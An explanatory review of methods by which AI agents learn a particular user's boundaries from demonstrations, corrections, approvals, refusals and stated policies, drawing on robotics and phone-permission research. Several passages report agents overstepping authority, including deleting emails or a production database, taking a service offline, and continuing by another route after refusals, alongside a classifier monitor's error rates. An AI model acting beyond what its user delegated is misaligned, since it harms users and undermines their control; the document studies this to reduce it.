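# Learning a particular user's boundaries from examples rather than stated rules

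## What a user's boundary is and what an agent can see of it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending mail, editing files, sharing data or making purchases, usually through a language model connected to other software. People differ in which of these actions they accept, and one person may accept an action in one setting and object to it in another. An agent therefore needs to estimate which actions its user would accept in a given setting. Learning a user's boundaries from examples means basing that estimate on particular cases, such as what the user has done, corrected, approved or refused, rather than only on rules the user has stated. Earlier research studied similar problems in smartphone permissions and in robots that infer what people want from how they behave.

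### The boundary

A(c) is the set of all actions an agent could take in a context c. The acceptable-action set, S(c), is the part of A(c) that this user accepts in that context, and the user's boundary is the line between S(c) and the rest of A(c). The agent has no direct access to S(c), so it works from an inferred boundary, which it estimates from examples.

A user's boundary depends a good deal on context. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who lets a phone application read her location because she is using a feature that needs it. If the same application later reads the same data for advertising, she may well object. Willingness to share can also vary within what looks like a single subject, such as travel. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205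 people train an imagined assistant to share their data. For travel tasks, participants chose "always share" in 43.9% of decisions involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, where the assistant would be fetching passport scans and visa records.

What counts as one action also matters. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an action by its mode (stay silent, ask, assist or act), its content and the channel it goes through. Suggesting a deletion and carrying it out are then two different actions, and a user can accept the first without accepting the second. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted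 a few emails. The deleted emails were promotions, and she lost nothing important. She might have agreed to every deletion had she seen it on the list, but she had not agreed to let the agent delete anything without asking.

Emily's case also shows that a user's boundary is different from their goal. The goal is the result the user wants, and the boundary limits what the agent may do to achieve it. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 286 tasks in which a judge scores completion and authorization separately. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction did not authorize. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier, a model that reviews its coding agent's planned actions and blocks some of them. The classifier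 has to decide whether the user authorized an action, not just whether the action is related to the user's goal. For example, a request to clean up branches does not authorize a batch deletion.

A user's boundary also differs from general norms of safety or manners. A test that looks only for harm would pass Emily's agent. A sensible general rule can also be wrong for a particular person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a hypothetical product that blocks passport details from going to any website except recognized airlines. The rule fails users who want to book through a specialty travel service and users who never want their passport details shared at all. Technical access doesn't mark the boundary either. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had opened a whole workspace to an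 agent while asking it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the user didn't expect.

Tang and colleagues take the stricter view that even a perfect estimate of what the user accepts doesn't give an agent permission to act. They keep two records. One is a belief about the user, including a guess at what the user would be willing to permit, and every reaction from the user updates it. The other is a ledger of actual permissions, with their purposes and expiry, which changes only when the user verifiably consents, alters the scope or withdraws consent. The agent can use an inferred boundary to decide what to propose, but the inference never adds a permission to the ledger. Wu and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that agents touch more data than anyone could reasonably be asked about, so something has to decide on the user's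 behalf. The strict view is persuasive for a wire transfer, but applying it to archiving a newsletter gives up much of the reason for having an agent.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agent oversteps when it does something the user would have refused, and blocks needlessly when it holds back from something the user would have accepted. Wijesekera and colleagues studied the same two errors on phones, calling them privacy violations and functionality losses. They collected decisions from 131 people and simulated the standard Android rule, under which the phone asks once for each combination of application and permission and reuses the answer. The median rates were similar, at 6.6% for privacy violations and 5.0% for functionality losses. Privacy violations probably do much more harm, because a user can always grant access to denied data later but nobody can take back disclosed data.

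Agents can widen this gap because they change things as well as read them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into types of failure, including "boundary violation", in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what users understood they had delegated. In one such incident, a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent. By contrast, when Anthropic's system needlessly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually just has to reconsider and retry by another path.

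This is only a tendency, because the harm from an error depends on the particular action as much as on the type of error. Emily can move an archived thread back in seconds, while an agent that holds back an urgent reply may lose its user a contract. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study weighed what could go wrong and whether they could undo it, so they judged deleting something with a backup very differently from making an irreversible change to a system.

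A little arithmetic shows how the costs should move an agent. Let p be the probability that the user would accept an action, k₁ the cost of an overstep and k₂ the cost of a needless block. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)k₁, and holding back has an expected cost of p·k₂. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > k₁ / (k₁ + k₂).

If overstepping and holding back needlessly are equally bad, the agent should act whenever the user is more likely than not to accept the action. If overstepping is nine times as bad, it should act only when the probability of acceptance, p, is above 90%. The agent can also escalate, which means handing the decision back to the user, but this interrupts the user and takes their attention. To choose well, the agent has to estimate how bad each error is as well as p. A record of yes and no answers mostly helps with p, because a refusal is recorded the same way whether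 the user found the action mildly annoying or disastrous.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic has published figures for its two-stage classifier. The first stage alone, a fast filter that leans toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and let through 6.6% of actions that went too far. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the filter flagged, cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through to 17%. (The 17% is based on only 52 actions, since real cases are hard to collect.) To reduce both errors together, an agent has to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones more accurately, which depends on its evidence about the user.

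### What the user's behaviour reveals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common way to read that evidence. They wrote about robots, but the scheme carries over. Treat anything the user does as a choice c from a set of options C, and ask what behaviour by the machine each option stands for. If r measures how much the user values a behaviour and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, then

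P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C and β expresses how reliably the user picks the best one. An agent can work backwards from the choices it sees to the values that would make them likely. Researchers still use the model: *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off.

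Two cautions apply to every kind of evidence below. First, the agent often cannot see what else the user could have done, and if it guesses wrongly, it will draw the wrong lesson. Second, r ranks actions but does not mark where the permitted ones end, so learning that a user likes one action better than another does not tell the agent whether the less-liked one is forbidden.

**Demonstrations.** When the user does a task, the agent sees only actions that the user accepts. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done instead, which makes it quite informative about what the person prefers. But it doesn't show whether the user avoided the alternatives or just didn't need them. An agent can also learn from the traces that people's past actions leave. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot can infer from an untrodden carpet beside a paved path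 that people have been walking around the carpet. A demonstration also doesn't show whether the user would let an agent take the same action. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that they would rather delete files or change system settings themselves than let an agent do it. An agent that learned from watching such a person delete a file would wrongly conclude that it may delete files too.

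**Corrections.** When a user changes, stops or undoes something the agent did, the agent learns that the user prefers the new version, but not whether its own version crossed a boundary or was merely worse. A user who rewrites the greeting in a drafted email probably did not object to the agent drafting it. If the user stops the agent, it learns that the user preferred stopping to whatever would have come next, but not which part of that the user objected to. A correction may also come after an overstep has already done harm.

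An approval places one proposed action inside the user's boundary, in the context where the agent proposed it. It can cover more if the interface lets the user say so. Wu and colleagues gave participants four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. A plain "approve" button doesn't distinguish between the first two. Anthropic found that in many of its classifier's misses, the classifier detected the danger but treated an earlier approval of something similar as consent to an action with much larger effects. An approval given without reading the request is also weak evidence of where the boundary lies.

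A refusal is the clearest sign an agent gets of what lies outside the boundary, but it rejects one action without giving the reason. Salerno and colleagues compare a user who does not want an agent to read a password file with one who does not want it to attempt anything that would need the password, and both press "deny". One of their interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected what he had meant. Assistants also differ in how a refusal affects later suggestions. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion and assistant programs, describes one assistant, Leon, that makes similar suggestions less often after a refusal and waits longer between them. Another, GAIA, has an instruction in its prompt not to repeat declined offers, so a refusal prevents repeat offers only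 as long as the model follows that instruction.

A user who watches an agent work and doesn't step in is also making a choice, since they could have stopped it. But an agent can't infer consent from silence when nobody is watching. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so their silence may only mean that they weren't watching.

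**Answers to queries.** A query is a question the agent asks the user to learn the boundary. The agent doesn't control when demonstrations and corrections arrive, but it can aim a query at the case it is least sure of. In Jeon and colleagues' simplest setting, where values add up linearly, a single comparison between two behaviours cuts the space of possible values in half. However, each answer settles only the question the agent thought to ask, and answering takes some of the user's attention.

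**Written policy.** Of the kinds of evidence covered here, only rules stated in advance are general from the start. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that direct statements of intent are more reliable than inference. Software can consistently and unambiguously check a rule that allows reading inside one project folder, for example. They also concede that no user can specify every permission before a task begins, and that users have never put some of their boundaries into words. A short policy also leaves some decisions open, as Yan (2026) shows in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. Of the 18 actions in a simulated day, five fell into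 none of these categories and ran automatically, and every "ask" rule only postponed the decision. Stating a rule also doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

### A log of four decisions

Suppose that an invented user, Ruth, has a mail agent that proposes each action and waits for her answer. Archiving takes a message out of the inbox and keeps it, and deleting removes it. So far the agent has this log:

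| Proposed action | Message | Ruth's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | A newsletter | Approved |
| Archive | A receipt | Approved |
| Delete | A newsletter | Approved |
| Delete | An email from a client | Refused |

The agent could now infer Ruth's boundary from what she does, corrects, approves and refuses. It could instead ask her, or follow a policy she has written. It could also combine these methods, for instance by turning her past decisions into draft rules for her to check. The choice depends on four disputed points: how much of her time each method takes, whether her approvals show what she wants, how the agent's boundary and hers diverge over time, and what happens in situations that no example covers.

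## Learning from demonstrations and corrections

Ruth sorted her own mail for years before she had an agent. She archived receipts, deleted newsletters and kept every message from a client, so an agent with access to that history could estimate her boundary before it proposed anything. Learning from the history takes none of her time, since she would have sorted the mail anyway. Corrections take a little, but she makes them because she wants the task done properly.

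### Limits that people follow but cannot state

The main argument for learning this way is that people follow many limits they have never put into words. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) give the example of a human driver who wants to minimize travel time but will still obey traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by, although nobody mentioned either. They argue that most goals have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that usually only the task is easy to specify.

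Many boundaries also depend on circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes cars merging on a highway. A small gap is fine in slow, crowded traffic and good weather, but fast traffic or bad weather calls for a larger one. An experienced driver adjusts the gap without working out a rule, and would probably struggle to write one. Even a simple distance can be hard to state. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that delivers food in a restaurant. Some diners feel secure when it comes within a foot or two, and others want it further away. Few could give their preferred distance in feet, though all would notice if the robot came too close.

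### How an action that never happens becomes evidence

Anwar and colleagues illustrate the basic inference with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion is sitting on the shorter route. Someone who knows about the lion takes the longer route. An observer who knows only that this person wants to arrive quickly can infer that there is some reason to avoid the shorter route.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this inference into a calculation. It starts from a model of the task that leaves out the limits to be learned. The model lists every path a person could take, where a path is a whole sequence of actions, and gives each path ξ a reward R(ξ), which might be higher for shorter paths. As in Jeon and colleagues' model of choice, the person picks a path with probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), so better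 paths are more likely. If the person also respects a constraint C, the forbidden paths drop out and the permitted ones share all the probability:

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise.

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the permitted paths. Forbidding more paths makes Z(C) smaller, so each remaining path becomes more probable. Let q be the share of probability that the forbidden paths would hold if the constraint did not exist. Each demonstration that avoids them is then 1/(1 − q) times as probable with the constraint as without it. For a set D of N independent demonstrations,

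P(D | C) / P(D | no constraint) = (1 / (1 − q))^N.

A single demonstration that breaks C makes this ratio zero, so the best-supported constraint is the one that rules out the behavior with the most total probability while allowing everything the person did.

Suppose that someone with no qualms about deleting client emails would delete at least one in 30% of inbox clear-outs. If Ruth clears her inbox five times and never deletes one, the evidence favours the constraint "don't delete client emails" over no constraint by (1/0.7)^5, or about 6 to 1. After ten such clear-outs, the ratio is about 35 to 1. Permanently erasing the whole archive is more serious and rarer, and an unconstrained person might do it in 1% of clear-outs. Ten clear-outs without it favour a constraint against it by only (1/0.99)^10, or about 1.1 to 1. It would take about 355 clear-outs to reach 35 to 1.

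The agent still has to combine these ratios with what it believed beforehand. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally likely at the start. If the agent instead assumes that one user in ten has a given limit, ten clear-outs with a combined ratio of 35 to 1 raise that 10% to about 80%, while ten with a combined ratio of 1.1 to 1 raise it to 11%. For rare and serious actions, then, the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on its starting assumption rather than on Ruth's history.

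The method must also limit what counts as a constraint. Otherwise, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything the person hasn't done, and Ruth's agent would refuse to archive a newsletter from any new sender. Scobee and Sastry considered only constraints that forbid one location, one type of action or one feature of the environment. They added these one at a time and stopped when the next one hardly improved the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Stopping later produced more false constraints, which for a user means more needless blocks. With fewer than ten demonstrations, stopping very late could make the predictions fit the data closely even though many of the constraints were wrong.

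In a test on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the method recovered most of the real constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal was in the bottom-right corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. They first learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, then looked for constraints that would explain the new routes. The method found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three patches of floor as off limits.

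### Larger problems and softer limits

Checking constraints one by one becomes impractical when there are too many possible situations to list. Anwar and colleagues' method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, instead uses a neural network that scores each action in each situation between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training alternates between two steps. The researchers first train a simulated agent to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding actions the network currently scores as forbidden. They then compare the agent's paths with the demonstrator's and adjust the network to raise the scores of what the demonstrator did and lower the scores of what only the agent did. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the same process as training a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the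 expert's. An added penalty discourages unnecessary prohibitions. Anwar and colleagues found that the learned constraints also worked for simulated agents with different bodies or different rewards. That would help a person whose agent learns a limit in one task and then does another task where the same limit applies.

These methods usually assume the reward is known. As Liu and colleagues explain, different combinations of rewards and limits can produce the same behaviour, so fixing the reward makes it easier to identify the limits.

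The constraints so far have been hard ones, which the demonstrator never breaks. If Ruth once deleted a client's email by accident, that would rule out a constraint against deleting client email. A soft constraint instead gives each action a penalty and requires the expected total to stay within a limit, so an occasional lapse need not rule it out. But it can also permit a heavily penalized action that is unlikely enough, which seems reasonable for misfiled newsletters but not for wire transfers.

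Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, tried to learn how serious each violation is, which yes-or-no answers don't show. A person sorts example paths into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. The algorithm then repeatedly proposes a change to its set of constraints and penalties. It keeps any change that explains the ranking better, and sometimes keeps one that explains it worse. Over many rounds, it builds a distribution over the sets that are consistent with the ranking. Somebody has to supply and rank bad examples, so watching the user work is no longer enough.

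An agent that keeps a distribution over possible limits can tell those it is confident about from those it has guessed. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses this uncertainty to choose the start and end points of the next demonstration, so that the person shows the robot the most informative route. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train policies that comply with several types of demonstrated constraint at once.

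### Learning limits from safe behaviour alone

Many of these methods need examples of unsafe behaviour, or let a simulated agent break the constraint while it learns. Ruth's agent can't delete client emails to find out whether she objects. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) aimed to learn constraints only from demonstrations that satisfied them.

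The method first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and uses the model to predict the result. Some of the altered versions are predicted to earn more reward than the original. If the expert chose the best permitted path, any path that earns more must break a constraint, so the method trains a neural network to mark these better paths as forbidden. The reward includes an estimate of what comes after the short stretch, so that a shortcut into a dead end doesn't count as an improvement. A second part of the training checks that the demonstrations look like the best choices available under the learned constraint.

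The researchers tested this in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They compared it with two earlier methods, ICSDICE and SMODICE, both of which also received lower-quality data that could include violations. To score each learned map, they divided the area that the learned and true forbidden regions shared by the total area that the two covered. A perfect map scores 1. The new method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. They then planned routes using the maps and measured the share of time spent in forbidden areas:

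| Maze | ICSDICE | New method | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

(Even with the true map, the simulated vehicle sometimes clipped corners.)

A harder test, repeated ten times, used five simulated robots, such as a four-legged walker. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 recorded steps of expert behaviour, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of worse behaviour to learn from. The new method still reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8%. The largest reduction was on one of the four-legged robots, from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000 to 2.8, though the reward also fell by about 10%.

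This is strong evidence that safe examples can reveal a limit, provided the demonstrator is good at the task and the reward is known. Ordinary users often aren't good at the task. Suppose Ruth archives newsletters one at a time because she has never noticed the button that archives them all. Because the button would save her effort, her never pressing it would be taken as a sign that she objects to it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu say that they don't expect their assumptions to hold exactly in practice, and they use the inference as a guide in training. With a user like Ruth, it would probably lead to blocking actions she doesn't object to.

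### What a push or a stop tells the agent

Corrections add evidence about the agent's own actions, including ones the user would never have tried. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which extends a 2017 paper by Bajcsy and others, treats a person's push on a robot as information about what the person wants. Ordinary robot controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the robot gives way and then returns to its original plan.

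Imagine a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and a person pushing it down. The robot works out how its whole planned path would change if it continued the push smoothly, and assumes that the person prefers the changed path. Suppose the value of a path is θ·Φ, where Φ measures features of the path, such as closeness to the table, and θ holds the weight that the person gives to each feature. If Φ_h describes the corrected path and Φ_r the robot's own, the push implies that

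θ·(Φ_h − Φ_r) > 0.

Any set of weights that fails this inequality is inconsistent with the push. Losey and colleagues keep a single best estimate of the weights instead of discarding the inconsistent sets outright. They move that estimate in the direction of Φ_h − Φ_r, so that a feature the person increased gains weight. The robot then replans the rest of the task.

Ten people tried this on a real robot arm with seven joints. The researchers set the goal and showed participants the desired path. Participants used less force and took less time with the learning robot than with an ordinary controller. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the ordinary controller, but they did not find it more predictable.

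A push can also teach something the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes the cup down may also tilt it, and the robot may learn that tilting is good. Losey and colleagues tried a version that updates only the feature the push changed most. In a study with 12 people, this version made fewer updates in the wrong direction and did better when participants had to fix both height and tilt. But when only the height was wrong, it learned the height less accurately than the version that updated every feature. The same problem arises when a user changes several things at once in an agent's draft.

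Losey and colleagues' robot learns preferences from corrections, and Xie and colleagues adapted this approach to learn a limit. Their robot starts with a large set of candidate limits, and each correction removes the candidates that don't fit it.

Suppose Ruth lets her agent delete newsletters once they reach a minimum age, and the agent knows only that this age is between 0 and 60 days. The agent starts at the midpoint by trying to delete a newsletter that is exactly 30 days old, and Ruth stops it. If age is the only thing that matters to her, her minimum must be above 30 days, which rules out half of the original range.

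Xie and colleagues' robots have several weights to learn at once, so each correction produces inequalities in θ. They write the limit as a function g_θ, which is negative while a plan ξ is acceptable and reaches zero at the boundary. They assume that a person correcting the robot is trying to reduce

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ)).

Here J is the cost of doing the task badly and γ sets how much weight safety gets. The second term rises steeply as the plan nears the boundary, which reflects the idea that people care more about safety when danger is close. A correction in direction a then gives two inequalities:

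⟨a, ∇B(ξ, θ)⟩ ≤ 0 and g_θ(ξ) < 0.

The first inequality means that moving in direction a would reduce B. The second means that the plan was still acceptable when the person corrected it. When g_θ is a weighted sum of features, both inequalities are linear in θ, so each makes a flat cut through the set of candidate values of θ. The robot next acts on a candidate near the centre of the remaining set, which guarantees that every correction removes a substantial share of the candidates. Only the direction of the push matters, so a person can't mislead the robot by pushing too hard.

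On a simulated pendulum, with a program supplying the corrections, this method needed an average of 11.76 corrections to find the limit, while a method that also used the strength of each correction needed 240.38. In tests that included simulation games with human players and a real robot arm pouring water, robots learned limits from tens of corrections. The method can also detect when none of its candidates fits the person, because the set of remaining candidates then shrinks towards the edge of the original range. This happened after seven corrections when the researchers deliberately left out the right answer. A personal agent could use that as a signal to escalate.

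For a robot arm, it makes sense to assume that the plan was still acceptable when the person corrected it, because people usually push the arm before it hits something. The assumption can fail badly for software, where an action may finish before anyone can react. If the agent deletes a client's email and Ruth restores it a minute later, g_θ(ξ) < 0 would record the deletion as acceptable to her. An agent that learns from undone actions has to reverse that inequality and know which corrections came too late.

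### What silence tells the agent

Xie and colleagues also assume that everything the robot did before an emergency stop was acceptable, which treats silence as consent. In the newsletter example, suppose the agent moves to 45 days, deletes a newsletter of that age and Ruth doesn't object. If the agent takes her silence as acceptance, it concludes that her minimum is between 30 and 45 days. But if she was in a meeting and her real minimum is 50, the agent has ruled out the correct value, and a method that only removes candidates can't restore it.

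Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, offer a more careful way to interpret silence. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person who expects a collision is likely to step in if the jar is glass, and less likely to if it is plastic. Whether people step in therefore depends on what they expect the robot to do, how bad that would be, and how much effort stepping in takes. For a person who has a particular alternative in mind, the model is

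P(step in) = Φ(gain − c).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 (not the path features above). The gain is how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, and c is the effort.

In an invented example, stepping in would gain nothing if the action is acceptable and 1 if it is bad. If stepping in takes no effort (c = 0), the person stays silent 50% of the time for the acceptable action and 16% for the bad one, so silence is about 3 times as likely after the acceptable action. If c is 2, the person stays silent 98% and 84% of the time, and the ratio is less than 1.2. The model also doesn't account for whether the person is paying attention, which is a serious weakness for agents whose users start a task and leave. If the person watches only half the time, the ratio falls to about 1.3 even when stepping in takes no effort.

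Korkmaz and Bıyık's robot jointly learns how a person does the task and what that person expects the robot to do, using both moments when the person intervenes and moments when they don't. In one test, a real robot arm had to fit a block through a matching hole. It started with a poor policy trained on 120 demonstrations. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while competing methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model was also better than two simpler predictors at predicting when they would intervene. The model assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, and the researchers first showed participants three of the robot's attempts. It also doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will recover from a mistake.

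Other methods use interventions more simply. *RLIF* (2023) treats each intervention as a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid the situations in which people step in. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes methods that change the robot's behaviour in the whole region around an intervention. The review also points out that people learn from the robot's response. They can see how it interpreted a correction if its behaviour changes right away, but they may not know which correction caused the change if it updates in batches. This is a good reason for a mail agent to show the user each new inference as it makes it.

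### From robot arms to inboxes

Most of these results come from robots and simulations, and none of the experiments involved an agent handling somebody's own mail or files, so the findings may not carry over to that setting. The demonstrators were often programs, including the trained policies that Papadimitriou and Brown used. The studies with people were small, and nearly all of Losey and colleagues' participants had technical backgrounds.

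The likelihood calculation doesn't depend on a robot. It needs a list of what the person could have done, a prediction of what someone without the limit would have done, and a record of what this person did. Software can provide a better record than a robot's sensors, since a mail program can log every archive, deletion and undo exactly. The prediction is much harder, because a robot's designer can often assume that people want a short route, but dealing with an inbox has no equally simple reward.

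A wrong prediction can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the agent predicts that a user with no limit on deleting client emails would delete one in 30% of clear-outs, when the true figure is 5%. After ten clear-outs in which the user deletes no client emails, the agent will calculate that the evidence favours a limit by 35 to 1, when the correct ratio is 1.7 to 1.

The agent could predict what Ruth will do from how other people handle their mail, but those people have limits too. If hardly anyone deletes client emails, the agent will expect Ruth not to delete them either, and will learn nothing about her limits when she doesn't. Comparing her with other users therefore works best for finding her unusual limits, and the agent would need to start out with the common ones.

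## Learning from approvals and refusals

Ruth cleared out her inbox ten times without deleting a client email, which could only suggest that she objects to deleting them. Her agent learned that she does when it proposed deleting one and she refused. An approval or refusal is direct evidence of whether this user accepts this action from an agent, so the agent doesn't have to work out what Ruth is trying to achieve or guess what somebody without her limits would have done.

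Refusals also give the agent examples from outside Ruth's boundary, which it could not get by watching her sort her own mail. Once it has examples of both kinds, estimating her boundary becomes an ordinary classification problem, in which the agent uses past cases labelled "yes" or "no" to estimate the probability that she would accept a new one. Software already collects these labels whenever it asks for permission, so an assistant could learn to predict the user's answers and gradually take over giving them.

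The case is strongest where there are too many requests for anyone to answer. In a 2017 study by Wijesekera and colleagues, apps on the monitored phones asked for sensitive data about once every six seconds. Even choosing fixed settings for each app takes well over a hundred decisions, according to *It's Automatic*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article (Spice, 2016).

### Predicting answers on phones

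*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested an assistant that sorts people into profiles. Their draft *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (2016) explains the method. The researchers first collected the permission settings of 84 Android users, who received daily messages about how often apps had used their data and, where known, why. A clustering algorithm then grouped people who had made similar choices about the same kinds of app, data and purpose. The assistant asked each new user a few questions about apps on their phone, used the answers to match them to a group, and recommended settings based on that group's choices.

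In a field study with 72 people, participants adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Daily reminders then encouraged them to review their settings, but they changed only 5.1% of those they had adopted. This is good evidence that people found the recommendations acceptable, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same settings unprompted, since accepting a suggestion is easier than thinking it through. The profiles also came from an unusual group. According to the draft, 78 of the 84 people who supplied the settings were men, and their median age was 23.

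A profile gives one answer for each app and type of data, regardless of the situation. Wijesekera and colleagues tried to predict the answer to each request separately. About once a day, they asked each of 131 participants whether they would have allowed an app to access something it had just accessed. Participants answered 4,224 prompts and would have refused 60% of the requests. Android's rule of asking once and reusing the answer matched people's later answers about 84% of the time.

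Their classifier used what data the app requested, whether the app was visible to the user, which app was in the foreground, and how often the user had refused similar requests. It learned first from the other 130 participants, then from the new user's own answers. Its median accuracy was 66.6% before the new user had answered anything and 96.8% after 12 answers.

That median combines very different results for two kinds of user. Just over half of the participants allowed at least 90% of requests or refused at least 90%, and the classifier could predict their answers almost immediately. The rest varied their answers with the circumstances. For them, the classifier's error rate after 12 answers was 43% lower than that of Android's rule, but its accuracy was still only about 80%. The classifier remained unsure of some predictions for ten of the 131 participants, all of whom varied their answers,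 and its median accuracy for those ten was about 60%.

Another problem with this study was that refusing a request had no effect, and participants knew it. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, therefore built the classifier into Android and gave people phones to use for a week. Refusals now took effect, though the system often sent an app harmless fake data to keep it from crashing, such as a recording of a whale when the app was refused the microphone.

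The 37 participants with usable data refused 24% of requests, so approving everything would have been right about 76% of the time. For the 31 whose phones ran the classifier properly, its median accuracy was 90.2%, against 80% for Android's rule. A version that ran on a separate computer after the study reached 94.7% for all 37. Most of the phone classifier's errors were oversteps. It predicted refusals, which show what lies outside the user's boundary, less well than approvals, perhaps partly because it had fewer of them to learn from. Its F-score, which combines the share of real refusals it predicted with the share of its predicted refusals that were right, was 0.50 for refusals and 0.83 for approvals, where 1 is perfect.

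### From a user's history to a prediction

Phone permissions cover a short list of items, such as location and contacts, but AI agents deal with a longer and less predictable list. Wu and colleagues gave participants tasks involving 142 specific kinds of data, whereas notable earlier models for personal assistants covered 15. Developers would have to retrain a conventional classifier whenever a new kind of data came up.

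Wu and colleagues instead used in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to examples in its prompt without retraining. They prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to act as a permission assistant and gave it the user's age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The prompt also listed the user's past decisions, with the task, the tool that requested the data, the kind of data and the user's answer for each. The model then predicted the user's answer to a new request and gave a confidence score.

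A language model has the advantage of being able to draw on a good deal of knowledge about the world. Suppose Ruth's agent wants to delete a receipt, which it has never proposed before. In the four decisions in her log, she let the agent archive a newsletter, archive a receipt and delete a newsletter, but not delete an email from a client. Because people sometimes need receipts for refunds or taxes, a language model can infer that a receipt may be more like the client's email than like the newsletter. But it could also infer that Ruth was only protecting her clients, and four decisions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

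Other people's decisions can help the agent predict Ruth's. Suppose 100 users gave the same four answers as Ruth and also answered a request to delete a receipt. If 80 of them refused, the agent has some reason to expect that Ruth will refuse too. This method is called collaborative filtering, and online shops use it to recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes.

Exact matches are rare in practice, so Wu and colleagues used a method called LightGCN. Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each request, in which most cells are empty because nobody has answered every request. The method represents each user u and each request r by a list of numbers, e_u and e_r. It repeatedly averages the lists of users and requests that recorded decisions connect, so people who decided alike end up with similar lists. To fill an empty cell, it multiplies the two lists entry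 by entry and adds up the results:

score(u, r) = e_u · e_r.

If the score is above a threshold, the method predicts that the user would share the data. It has no data to base a prediction on when nobody has answered a request like the new one.

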